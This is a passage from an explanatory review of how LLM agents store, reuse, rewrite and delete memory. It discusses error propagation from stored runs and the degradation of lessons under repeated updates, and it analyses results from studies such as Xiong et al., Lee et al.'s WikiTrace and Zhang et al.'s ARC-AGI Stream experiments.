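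With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on 1,711 questions from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose most, from 45.7% to 72.8%, on questions about conflicting information. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to recovering details that the system had lost when it first wrote its records and that remained only in the original conversation. The method includes several kinds of repair, so the overall gain doesn't measure the value of source links alone. An agent can use such a link only if the harness keeps the original text after compaction.

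A date helps an agent judge whether a note might be out of date. Suppose a supplier's prices change at random, once every 50 days on average. The probability that a price noted *t* days ago has changed since then is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/50</sup>

The probability that the noted price is out of date is about 10% after 5 days and 63% after 50. If acting on a wrong price costs 20 times as much as checking it, a check is worthwhile once this probability exceeds 1 in 20, which happens after about two and a half days. Without a date, the agent can't tell a recent note from one it wrote two months ago, but a date won't reveal that the agent misread the price when it wrote the note.

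Neither *MemDoctor* nor *TEPA* measures the effect of dates separately. In *TEPA*, preferring recent records did not prevent the failures after the reversal. The newest record can be wrong if the agent hasn't yet seen evidence of the change, so the agent sometimes has to look for that evidence.

### Checking before acting

An agent can catch both outdated and mistaken notes by checking them against its environment, provided it consults something that its own error hasn't affected. The vending agents could easily have checked the inventory again before accusing a supplier or closing the business, and they would have seen that the goods had arrived.

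In Serval's counter experiment, the model made no counting errors when the software supplied the correct count with every record. This result measures the benefit of supplying a correct value automatically. An agent that has to decide when to check will sometimes skip the check, as the AppWorld agents did when a false receipt marked their work as done.

A harness can require the check before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. In the invoice example, it could make the agent reopen the original invoice and look up the latest bank transactions before sending the supplier $360. The invoice would show that the agent had misread the total, and the transactions would show a payment made since it wrote its note.

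## Reusing records of earlier tasks

Many agents store a record of each finished task and reread it when a similar task comes up. If the record contains a mistake that nobody caught, the agent can treat that mistake as an example to follow.

When a task arrives, the harness searches its memory for the most similar earlier tasks and puts their records in the context. The model uses these records as worked examples for the new task. The harness then stores a record of the new task and what the agent did, which later searches can retrieve. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) describes a common version of this loop in which the agent also summarizes its runs before reusing them.

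A wrong run can affect later tasks once the harness stores it. Suppose our bookkeeping agent saves its whole run on the $1,480 invoice, including the misread total and the $360 it entered as outstanding. A month later the same supplier sends another invoice. The harness ranks records by similarity without checking whether they are right, so the wrong run probably comes first. If the agent follows it and enters another shortfall, the memory will hold two wrong runs on this supplier, and the search will probably find both the month after. Deleting the first run would no longer remove the error. An error can also return through general rules that the agent writes from its records, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls error reproduction.

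*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this loop in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, worked through 2,392 tasks and read four records of earlier tasks for each. AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over the next three seconds, worked through 2,000 tasks and read one record for each. CIC-IoT Agent, which identifies the type of attack in a sample of network traffic, worked through 1,200 tasks and read three records for each.

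### Following a similar record

When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output tended to resemble the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. For EHRAgent, they compared questions by converting each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compared the resulting programs with a plagiarism detector for code. As agents worked through the tasks and added records to their memory, the running averages of the two similarities rose together. The researchers call the correlation strong and show it in graphs, but they don't state a coefficient. They found the same pattern in AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

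The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar questions tend to have similar right answers, so two good programs for nearly the same question would look alike even if the agent ignored its memory. Two running averages can also rise together because the memory is growing. For AgentDriver, the paper's appendix describes output similarity as a comparison between the planned path and the correct one. That would measure accuracy instead, though the description may be a mistake.

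A test that changed the content of the examples gives better evidence. For each way of managing AgentDriver's memory, Xiong and colleagues made a second version that retrieved the same examples but showed the correct path in place of the one the agent had stored. From the start, the agent did worse with its own paths than with the correct ones. When it stored every run, or filtered them loosely, the gap widened as it worked through more tasks. This would be expected if flawed paths were producing more flawed paths, which the researchers call error propagation.

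When the agent stored only successful runs, it did worse than the corrected version at first but overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks, which surprised Xiong and colleagues. One possible reason is that the filter kept paths the model could plan itself, which may be easier for it to imitate than the recorded ones.

They also tested a memory that was flawed from the start. They added random noise, with a mean of zero and a variance of 5, to the paths in AgentDriver's starting memory and ran the first 500 tasks. Performance dropped rapidly, even when the agent stored nothing new. A bad path in a fixed memory can mislead the agent repeatedly, but it can't produce more bad records. The drop therefore reflects the direct harm of poor examples, and the widening gap in the earlier test is better evidence that errors multiply.

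### Choosing what to store

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for storing runs, all starting from the same memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store every run | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
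| Store runs a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Store runs that match the answer key | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing. For CIC-IoT Agent, the difference was only three tasks out of 1,200. Checking runs against the answer key gave the best results for all three agents, beating the fixed memory by 22, 10 and 3 percentage points.

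The answer key stood in for a careful human reviewer. An agent in ordinary use has no answer key, so these gains are closer to what a nearly perfect checker could achieve than to what a developer should expect.

The language model's approval was a much weaker test. For EHRAgent, it was just the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. This check admitted about 1,780 runs, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so well over half of the admitted runs must have been wrong. EHRAgent still did more than twice as well with this check as when it stored every run. The check may have helped by removing runs that broke down before reaching an answer, which would make especially poor examples.

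AgentDriver's memory started with only recorded, correct paths. To decide which new runs to add, a separate prompt asked a model whether the path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. This loose check let in about 980 runs, at least 240 of which had failed by the researchers' measure. With worse paths mixed with the correct ones, the agent did worse than if it had stored no new runs.

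A toy model with invented numbers shows which of a checker's mistakes matter. Suppose an agent reads one past record per task, and makes an error 10% of the time after a correct record and 70% of the time after a wrong one. If *w* is the share of stored runs that are wrong, the agent's error rate is

*x* = 0.1 + 0.6*w*

If the checker admits a share *u* of wrong runs and a share *v* of correct ones, the share of wrong runs among those it stores is

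*w* = *ux* / (*ux* + *v*(1 − *x*))

Solving the two equations together gives the error rate in the long run:

| Checker | Wrong runs admitted | Correct runs admitted | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Lenient | 50% | 100% | 15% |
| Careful | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| Misled | 90% | 60% | 40% |

In the long run, only the ratio between the rates at which a checker admits wrong and correct runs matters. A checker that admits 5% of wrong runs and 50% of correct ones does as well as the careful checker in the table, though the memory fills more slowly. Rejecting good runs therefore does fairly little harm. A checker that admits wrong runs at a higher rate than correct ones is worse than no checker, and this could happen if it judges new runs by the records already in memory. In the invoice example, such a checker would approve another shortfall from the supplier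 and flag the first correct total.

### Deleting what doesn't help

A filter on storage can't remove bad records that are already stored. Xiong and colleagues tried rules for deleting records later. One rule removes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another removes a record if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and has usually done badly on those tasks. When the answer key was used to check results, EHRAgent dropped a record if 70% or fewer of the tasks that used it had succeeded.

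They also combined the rules. Their formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, but the combined memories were smaller than those under either rule alone, so the program must have deleted records that met either condition. The table shows accuracy under each rule, with the same checker deciding what to store and judging how useful each record had been.

| Checker | Records deleted | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
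|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Answer key | Rarely retrieved | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Answer key | Poor history | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Answer key | Combined rule | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Rarely retrieved | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Language model | Poor history | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
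| Language model | Combined rule | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely retrieved records mainly saved space. With the answer key as the checker, it cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. No agent lost more than two percentage points with either checker. Under the combined rule, EHRAgent kept 248 records and got its highest score.

Deleting records with a poor history raised accuracy for all three agents when the checker was reliable. With the language model as checker, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, to well below its level with the fixed memory it started with. A checker that makes mistakes lets bad runs into memory and later deletes good ones. Even with a perfect checker, a record can be marked down for a failure it didn't cause if the agent reads several records at once. EHRAgent, for example, reads four, and the result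 of the task counts toward the history of each.

Some of the records this rule removed had passed the answer-key check. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often looked relevant to a new task but led to outputs unlike the stored ones, so they gave the agent little guidance. They call this misaligned experience replay. In the version published in 2026, they stress that a run that seems correct can still be a misleading example, and that the results of later tasks, which the agent produces anyway, are evidence of a record's quality. This evidence is reliable only if the method used to judge those results is accurate.

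Cui, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Closing the Feedback Loop* that deletion is also risky, because an agent that has deleted an outdated insight won't have it if the old conditions return. An archive like TEPA's avoids some of this loss.

### What an average can hide

Agents can improve substantially by reusing records of their good runs. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that simply accumulating successful trajectories raised success from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld's household chores and from 55% to 64% on the Wordcraft task. But an agent whose average success rises may still fail some tasks it could solve before.

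Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured the two effects separately. They ran an agent three times on each task without memory and took the majority result as its usual one. Gain is the rate at which the agent with memory solves tasks it usually failed. Regression is the rate at which it fails tasks it usually solved. If the agent usually solves a share *p* of tasks without memory, memory changes its success rate by

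(1 − *p*) × Gain − *p* × Regression

The more tasks an agent solves without memory, the more tasks bad advice can make it fail. For memory to help an agent that already solves 80% of its tasks, Gain has to be more than four times Regression, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times as high.

The table shows the average number of tasks that changed result in each trial on two of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks. Without memory, the agent usually solved 125 of PlanCraft's 200 Minecraft crafting tasks and 158 of the 210 tasks in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. ExpeL is an existing memory system that keeps a list of general rules. The other two rows give results for the team's own lessons, without and with links to the runs they came from.

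| Memory | PlanCraft: newly solved | PlanCraft: newly failed | AppWorld: newly solved | AppWorld: newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 16.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Lessons without links | 43.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 14.0 |
| Lessons with links | 52.7 | 3.0 | 29.0 | 12.7 |

With ExpeL, the results of 32 PlanCraft tasks and about 41 AppWorld tasks were different, but the total score on each benchmark was almost the same. A developer whose users depend on particular tasks would want to know which ones the agent no longer completed.

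Not all of these changes are due to memory, because a language model can act differently each time it attempts a task. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved, averaged over eight sets of tasks. With their lessons but no links, it failed 6.5%. On balance, the lessons made the agent more reliable on these tasks, even though some lessons caused failures.

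### Failures that trace back to memory

To find failures caused by memory, Lee and colleagues selected tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. They found 355 such failures across five memory systems. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged. It could attribute a failure to memory only if the agent had referred to a stored item or followed its recommended steps.

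The model traced 52% of the failures to a memory item the agent had followed. In 70 cases, the item was wrong. In 41, the agent applied a sound item outside its proper scope, and in 45 it misread or stretched one. In the other 28, it followed a sound item and overlooked a better one. The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory, which is consistent with some failures also occurring on reruns without memory. The model based these labels on the agent's written reasoning, so it may have missed influences the agent didn't mention or taken a stated reason too literally.

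Even a correct stored item can cause a failure. In one AppWorld task, Ronald had sent a message asking the user to order some goods and request payment for them. The agent did both, then recalled a stored item about replying to people who ask for information by text. It sent Ronald a confirmation that nobody had requested, and failed the task because this made an extra change to the phone app's data.

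In another case, the memory system ExpeL derived a wrong rule from runs that included evidence against it. The rule was that ALFWorld's lamp tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand. An agent following this rule turned on a lamp next to a vase and declared the task finished, but the task also required it to be holding the vase. In one of the runs ExpeL had used, the lamp had been on for several steps with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

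### Keeping the source within reach

Lee and colleagues attribute wrong lessons to the fact that a label of success or failure doesn't identify which of a run's many actions mattered, so a model that writes lessons from the run has to guess. Their system, WikiTrace, stores up to three short lessons from each run and links them to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record. The agent sees every lesson at the start of a task. It is instructed to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails.

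With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WikiTrace raised the average score over the eight sets of tasks from 79.5 without memory to 90.2. The same lessons without links reached 87.0, so most of the gain came from the lessons themselves. Linking them added the other 3.2 points and cut Regression from 6.5% to 4.5%, but raised the cost per task by about 17%. The links added 1.8 points with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, which was tested on three of the sets.

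The links may not account for all of this difference, because the version without links also lacked the instruction to check doubtful lessons. On the three text-based benchmarks, the agent with WikiTrace did better than the agent with lessons alone even in runs where it never opened a source. In those runs it also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The instruction may have made the agent more selective about which lessons it used. Testing the agent with the same instruction but without the source files would show how much the files contribute.

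Opening a source seemed to help more when the agent had run into a problem or doubted a lesson. In those runs, WikiTrace beat the lessons alone by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when the agent opened a source without such a reason. The opened record changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs in which it looked. However, the agent chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways.

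The researchers built WikiTrace's memory from runs the agent had made without memory, and the agent also added nothing to it during the tests. Wrong runs therefore could not lead to more wrong runs in memory, the way they did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Links to sources might be less useful in a memory that keeps growing, because the agent could check a lesson against a source run that had itself copied an earlier mistake.

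The two studies seem to disagree about whether storing failed runs helps. Xiong and colleagues' agents did best when they stored only successes. Lee and colleagues tested agents on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, and found that lessons from failed runs alone gave better scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and that using both was best. The results probably differ because Xiong and colleagues' agents read stored runs as examples to imitate, with nothing to mark the bad ones, whereas WikiTrace labels failed runs and tries to explain them.

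Those explanations can be wrong, and lessons drawn only from failures broke the most tasks. Without links to their sources, these lessons produced a Regression of 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. Access to the sources lowered the rates to 7.1% and 8.9%.

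## Rewriting experience into lessons

WikiTrace writes each lesson once, from a single run, and doesn't revise it. Many other systems merge lessons across runs and keep rewriting them after new ones. Developers hope that an agent can improve this way without changing its model's weights, but each rewrite can lose or distort what the agent had learned.

Suppose our bookkeeping agent correctly handles three payments that are slightly below their invoices. A bank fee explains the first difference, an early-payment discount the second and a credit note the third, so the agent marks all three invoices as paid. From these runs it writes a rule: "If a fee, discount or credit note explains a small shortfall, mark the invoice as paid." At the next update it shortens this to "Small shortfalls are normal; mark the invoice as paid," which introduces an error by dropping the need for an explanation. It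 then closes an invoice on which the company still owes $40. Nobody complains that month, so the run looks like a success, and at the next rewrite the agent describes the rule as confirmed by four cases.

### Getting worse at solved problems

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when a model draws its lessons only from correct solutions. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to new grids. Their version, ARC-AGI Stream, has six families. The family determines which objects in the grid matter, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, and a separate operation determines how they change, such as in colour. The model answers with a short Python program. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can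 tell when a lesson mixes up different families.

One experiment started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them one at a time, received the correct program for each, and updated its written lessons after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) with those lessons in its context. When it instead wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved all 19, or 18 according to the paper's appendix.

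Zhang and colleagues report the size of the drop inconsistently. They write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles and in the introduction that it fails on 46%, while elsewhere they give 54% as its accuracy. The model solved 10 of 19 puzzles, a failure rate of about 47%, so the 54% in the abstract is evidently the accuracy.

Over ten repetitions, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% when it updated its lessons after every puzzle and 70.0% when it wrote them in one pass. Even so, writing them in one pass was not as safe as the first result suggested.

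Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the model did not solve these puzzles reliably even without it. Across all 33 puzzles that the model solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, it averaged only 58.5%. That average would have been at least 79% if it had solved the original 19 every time. The comparison between the two ways of updating is more reliable evidence, since both used the same puzzles.

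| Memory | Average accuracy on the 33 puzzles | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round the average had hardly changed, but the model now failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Chance can't explain this, because a puzzle that the model solves half the time would go unsolved in ten runs only about once in a thousand. On the other 22 puzzles, its accuracy works out at about 83%, compared with at most 63% without memory. The lessons had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. By round ten it was failing two more puzzles in every run, and its accuracy on the rest had fallen to about 64%.

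Zhang and colleagues found similar declines on other tasks. On ALFWorld, agents that updated their lessons in batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than agents that drew lessons from the same runs in one pass. On WebShop, a simulated shop, lessons from 8 runs raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 0.20 to 0.64, but with lessons from 128 runs it scored only 0.20 again.

### How lessons go wrong

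A model has to group related experiences before it can write a general lesson from them. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The model then tried a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It looked for a frame, hollowed out what it found and returned an empty grid. It failed all ten test grids, although it had passed all ten when working without the lesson.

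The model could tell the families apart given enough steps. When it could save examples without summarizing them, it kept some from every family, but only after 71 steps with eight new examples each. It often merged examples from different families when it had to write lessons at every step.

Mixing different kinds of task in one update also made lessons worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the problem from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it trains on new tasks. Mixing tasks should reduce that kind of forgetting.

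A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In an ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 wrote ten initial lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano then rewrote the memory 200 times. By the last rewrite, 21 of the 38 lessons contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets" with a desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks required examining an object under one. GPT-5 nano had also dropped useful advice, such as that an agent can cool an object without putting it inside the fridge. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the initial lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no memory. A stronger model might have done less damage to the lessons.

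Vote counts can make a degraded lesson look well supported. In ExpeL, a rule gains a vote whenever a model endorses or edits it. In one test, the top rule started with 28 votes and gave specific advice on how to examine an object. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, but it had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current goal, which applies to any task. Most of the votes had gone to earlier versions with different content.

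Lessons can also fail by fitting the examples too closely. When researchers repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, its lessons kept working on those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. A developer who tests a memory only on tasks the agent has already seen can therefore miss this failure.

An agent can also draw false lessons from its own failures. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failed programs and their wrong outputs, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a fragment of code that recurred in the failures as a deliberate method and wrote a rule about letter-like shapes whose strokes need shifting, though no puzzle involved such shapes. Two of the five lessons in its final memory described this rule.

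### Writing new lessons while reading old ones

Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update to find out which part of the process causes the damage. The model received solved puzzles one at a time and had to update its memory after each. They then tested it on different puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it averaged 38.6% on these test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
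|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing the model from rewriting lessons in place raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, no more than the score's standard deviation over ten runs. Also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20 points. These figures don't clearly support the researchers' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. The model seems to have written worse lessons when it could see its earlier, imperfect ones, much as a flawed history raised error rates in the running-sum experiment.

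With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old lessons no longer helped. After 200 puzzles, the model scored 58% with the lessons visible and 56% with them hidden. Zhang and colleagues suggest that old lessons bias new ones but also help the model place new material. The bias would matter more over 400 updates of one puzzle each than over the 50 updates needed for the same puzzles in groups of eight.

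Hiding old lessons isn't a practical solution either, because the model can't avoid duplicating them. In the tests with eight puzzles per update, it accumulated almost five times as many entries and eventually exceeded its context window. Waiting longer between updates is easier. A model that rewrote its lessons after every 32 puzzles scored 59.0%, compared with 43.2% when it rewrote them after every puzzle. Even with the old lessons hidden, the model scored lower than with the original solutions, so some information was lost the first time it turned a solution into a lesson.

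### Agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent might avoid these problems if it could decide what to keep. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete entries, and each ran with its largest reasoning budget. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
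|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

GLM 5.2 lost everything it had gained, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 did worse than they had without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 of the 18 percentage points it had gained. The researchers state in a caption that every model fell back to its original level or lower, but Sonnet did not.

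Scores are likely to fall somewhat from their peak even if memory stays equally good, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's improvement at its peak was a single puzzle. The 22-point falls in GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much harder to attribute to luck. Agents with this much freedom can evidently still harm their memory, although the results for the two strongest models are less decisive.

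A growing context probably doesn't explain the 22-point fall. The researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, and increasing the padding from about 99,000 to 791,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6. This comparison doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

Part of the harm came from the model relying too heavily on its lessons. The researchers used GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, to help GPT-5.4 work with lessons that had deteriorated over ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt GEPA selected instructed the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint, work out the rule from the current puzzle first, and ignore the strategy if it conflicted with that rule.

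### ACE and its playbook

Some developers of memory systems already knew that repeated rewriting was risky. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call context collapse in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. On AppWorld, this memory contained 18,282 tokens at step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without memory.

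The ACE system adds to its memory in small pieces. One instance of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes them as short entries. An ordinary program adds the entries to a list called a playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent, and the system removes near-duplicates. ACE's developers argue that models, unlike people, work better from long, detailed instructions than from concise, general ones. They report average gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks.

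Zhang and colleagues compared three systems against a simpler memory, which put logs of earlier runs in the context and never merged them into general lessons. The three systems included ACE and Agent Workflow Memory, which turns runs into reusable procedures. The ALFWorld figures are averages of four repetitions.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | All logs | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
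|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.6% | 91.1% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 50.5% | 81.9% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

On ALFWorld, the logs were far better than any of the lessons. On AppWorld, the differences were smaller, and ACE was the best method with Claude Haiku 4.5 and, when it could learn from correct answers, also with Qwen3.5-27B, where it scored 76%. A model had summarized each run in the AppWorld logs in prose, so the comparison is evidence against merging runs into general lessons, but not against summarizing a run.

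ACE had also tested putting examples directly in the context, which raised the average AppWorld score of a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, only from 42.4% to 46.0%. The value of raw examples depends on the model and on which examples it is given.

ACE's design protects against sudden collapse, but its performance can still decline. In tests of up to 400 steps on AppWorld, it fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. All seven memory systems in these tests declined from their peak in at least one setting. The tests didn't include ReasoningBank, which stores lessons about reasoning, so they don't show whether its memory holds up better.

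Some of ACE's entries were too specific. One lesson for lamp tasks was to turn on the lamp, check that the vase was on the desk and finish by taking the vase, which is useless to an agent looking for a CD on a shelf.

### Why agents still need lessons

An agent eventually accumulates more logs than fit in its context window. At 500 tokens each, 2,000 logs fill a million-token window. The agent then has to choose which logs to read, and one that resembles the current task can lead it to copy an old mistake, as in the experience-following experiments. Even when all the logs fit, reading more of them can lower performance. On WebShop, GPT-5 mini's average reward was 0.63 with 32 logs and 0.53 with all of them.

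Logs also transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks. A log of heating an egg contains the steps for that egg in that kitchen. An agent that has to heat a mug elsewhere needs the general lesson that it should pick up the object before using the microwave. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents cannot rely on raw records in the long term, because compressing experience and applying it to new tasks require abstraction. They recommend writing lessons selectively, after a delay, and keeping the original records so that the agent can return to them.

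It is less clear that a model can decide for itself when to write lessons. In one set of ARC-AGI Stream runs, agents that could keep raw examples generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to turn everything into lessons. But over ten repetitions with GPT-5.4, the agents with a choice did better with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%) and worse with eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

Stored lessons can be better than nothing. *More Memory, Worse Agents* compares several kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, with three models on each. Every agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks.

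| What the agent kept | Average success | Settings in which it beat no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | – |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Logs | 53.5% | 9 of 9 |
| Logs, with temporary lessons for each task | 59.9% | 9 of 9 |

The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents without memory in every setting, but on average they did worse than agents that kept only logs. Adding lessons to the logs lowered the average by about four percentage points.

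### Deleting a rule but not its effects

A wrong rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has stored the rule that small shortfalls are normal, and closes ten underpaid invoices because of it. An accountant deletes the rule, but the records of those ten closures remain, and none shows any sign of trouble. The next time the agent looks for lessons in its records, it may find this pattern and write the same rule again.

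To stop the agent from reproducing errors this way, the accountant would also have to correct or exclude the ten records and delete any other rules the agent had derived from them.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* divides the risk into three probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the records used for a new lesson include a run in which the agent had a harmful lesson in its context. Let *α* be the probability that the new lesson is then harmful too, and *η* the probability that the system stores it. The probability that one update produces and stores a harmful lesson in this way is

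*q* × *α* × *η*

With invented values of 40%, 50% and 80%, the result is 16% per update. Deleting the old lesson does not lower *q* while its records stay in use. Leaving out those records would lower *q*, and reviewing new lessons before storing them would lower *η*. The formula covers a single update and does not imply that harmful lessons multiply over time.

The evidence that this happens in practice is only correlational. The researchers flagged a lesson as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs with a flagged lesson in context. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld.

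Task difficulty could produce the same correlation. If agents retrieve a lesson mainly for hard tasks, it will seem harmful even if its advice is good. Agents would probably retrieve a later lesson drawn from those tasks when they face similar ones, so it would seem harmful too. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't establish whether the new lesson contained the old error. They also give no group sizes, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

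They also tested how wrong lessons directly affect task success. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with lessons that GPT-5.5 had written to be either useful or wrong. It succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. The wrong lessons did little harm in this test, perhaps because the model was already failing most of the tasks. The test ended before the agent could write new lessons from its runs. A direct test of error reproduction would delete the wrong lessons after the runs, then check whether the agent writes them again more often than an agent that never read them.

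### Discarding guidance after use

*More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes a remedy that keeps the logs and discards the lessons. For each task, the agent finds similar past runs. It then reads their logs directly, extracts useful actions from the successful runs, draws up a plan from the successful runs, or writes warnings based on the failed ones. After the task, the system saves the new log and its outcome but deletes the guidance, which the researchers call anti-persistence.

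The system usually chooses among the four options by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. It gives each option a score:

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of similar tasks found and *n* the number on which the agent used that option. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and the reward is slightly lower if the option required an extra call to the model. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried. With ten similar tasks, it adds 0.54 to an option used twice and 0.38 to one used four times.

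To test whether discarding guidance matters, the researchers ran the same system with and without storing the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four cases, and helped the weaker model by far the most. With stored guidance, Llama 4 Scout scored slightly below the 29.3% it achieved on ALFWorld with no memory. Averaged over all nine settings, an agent that wrote fresh guidance needed about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for one that only read logs.

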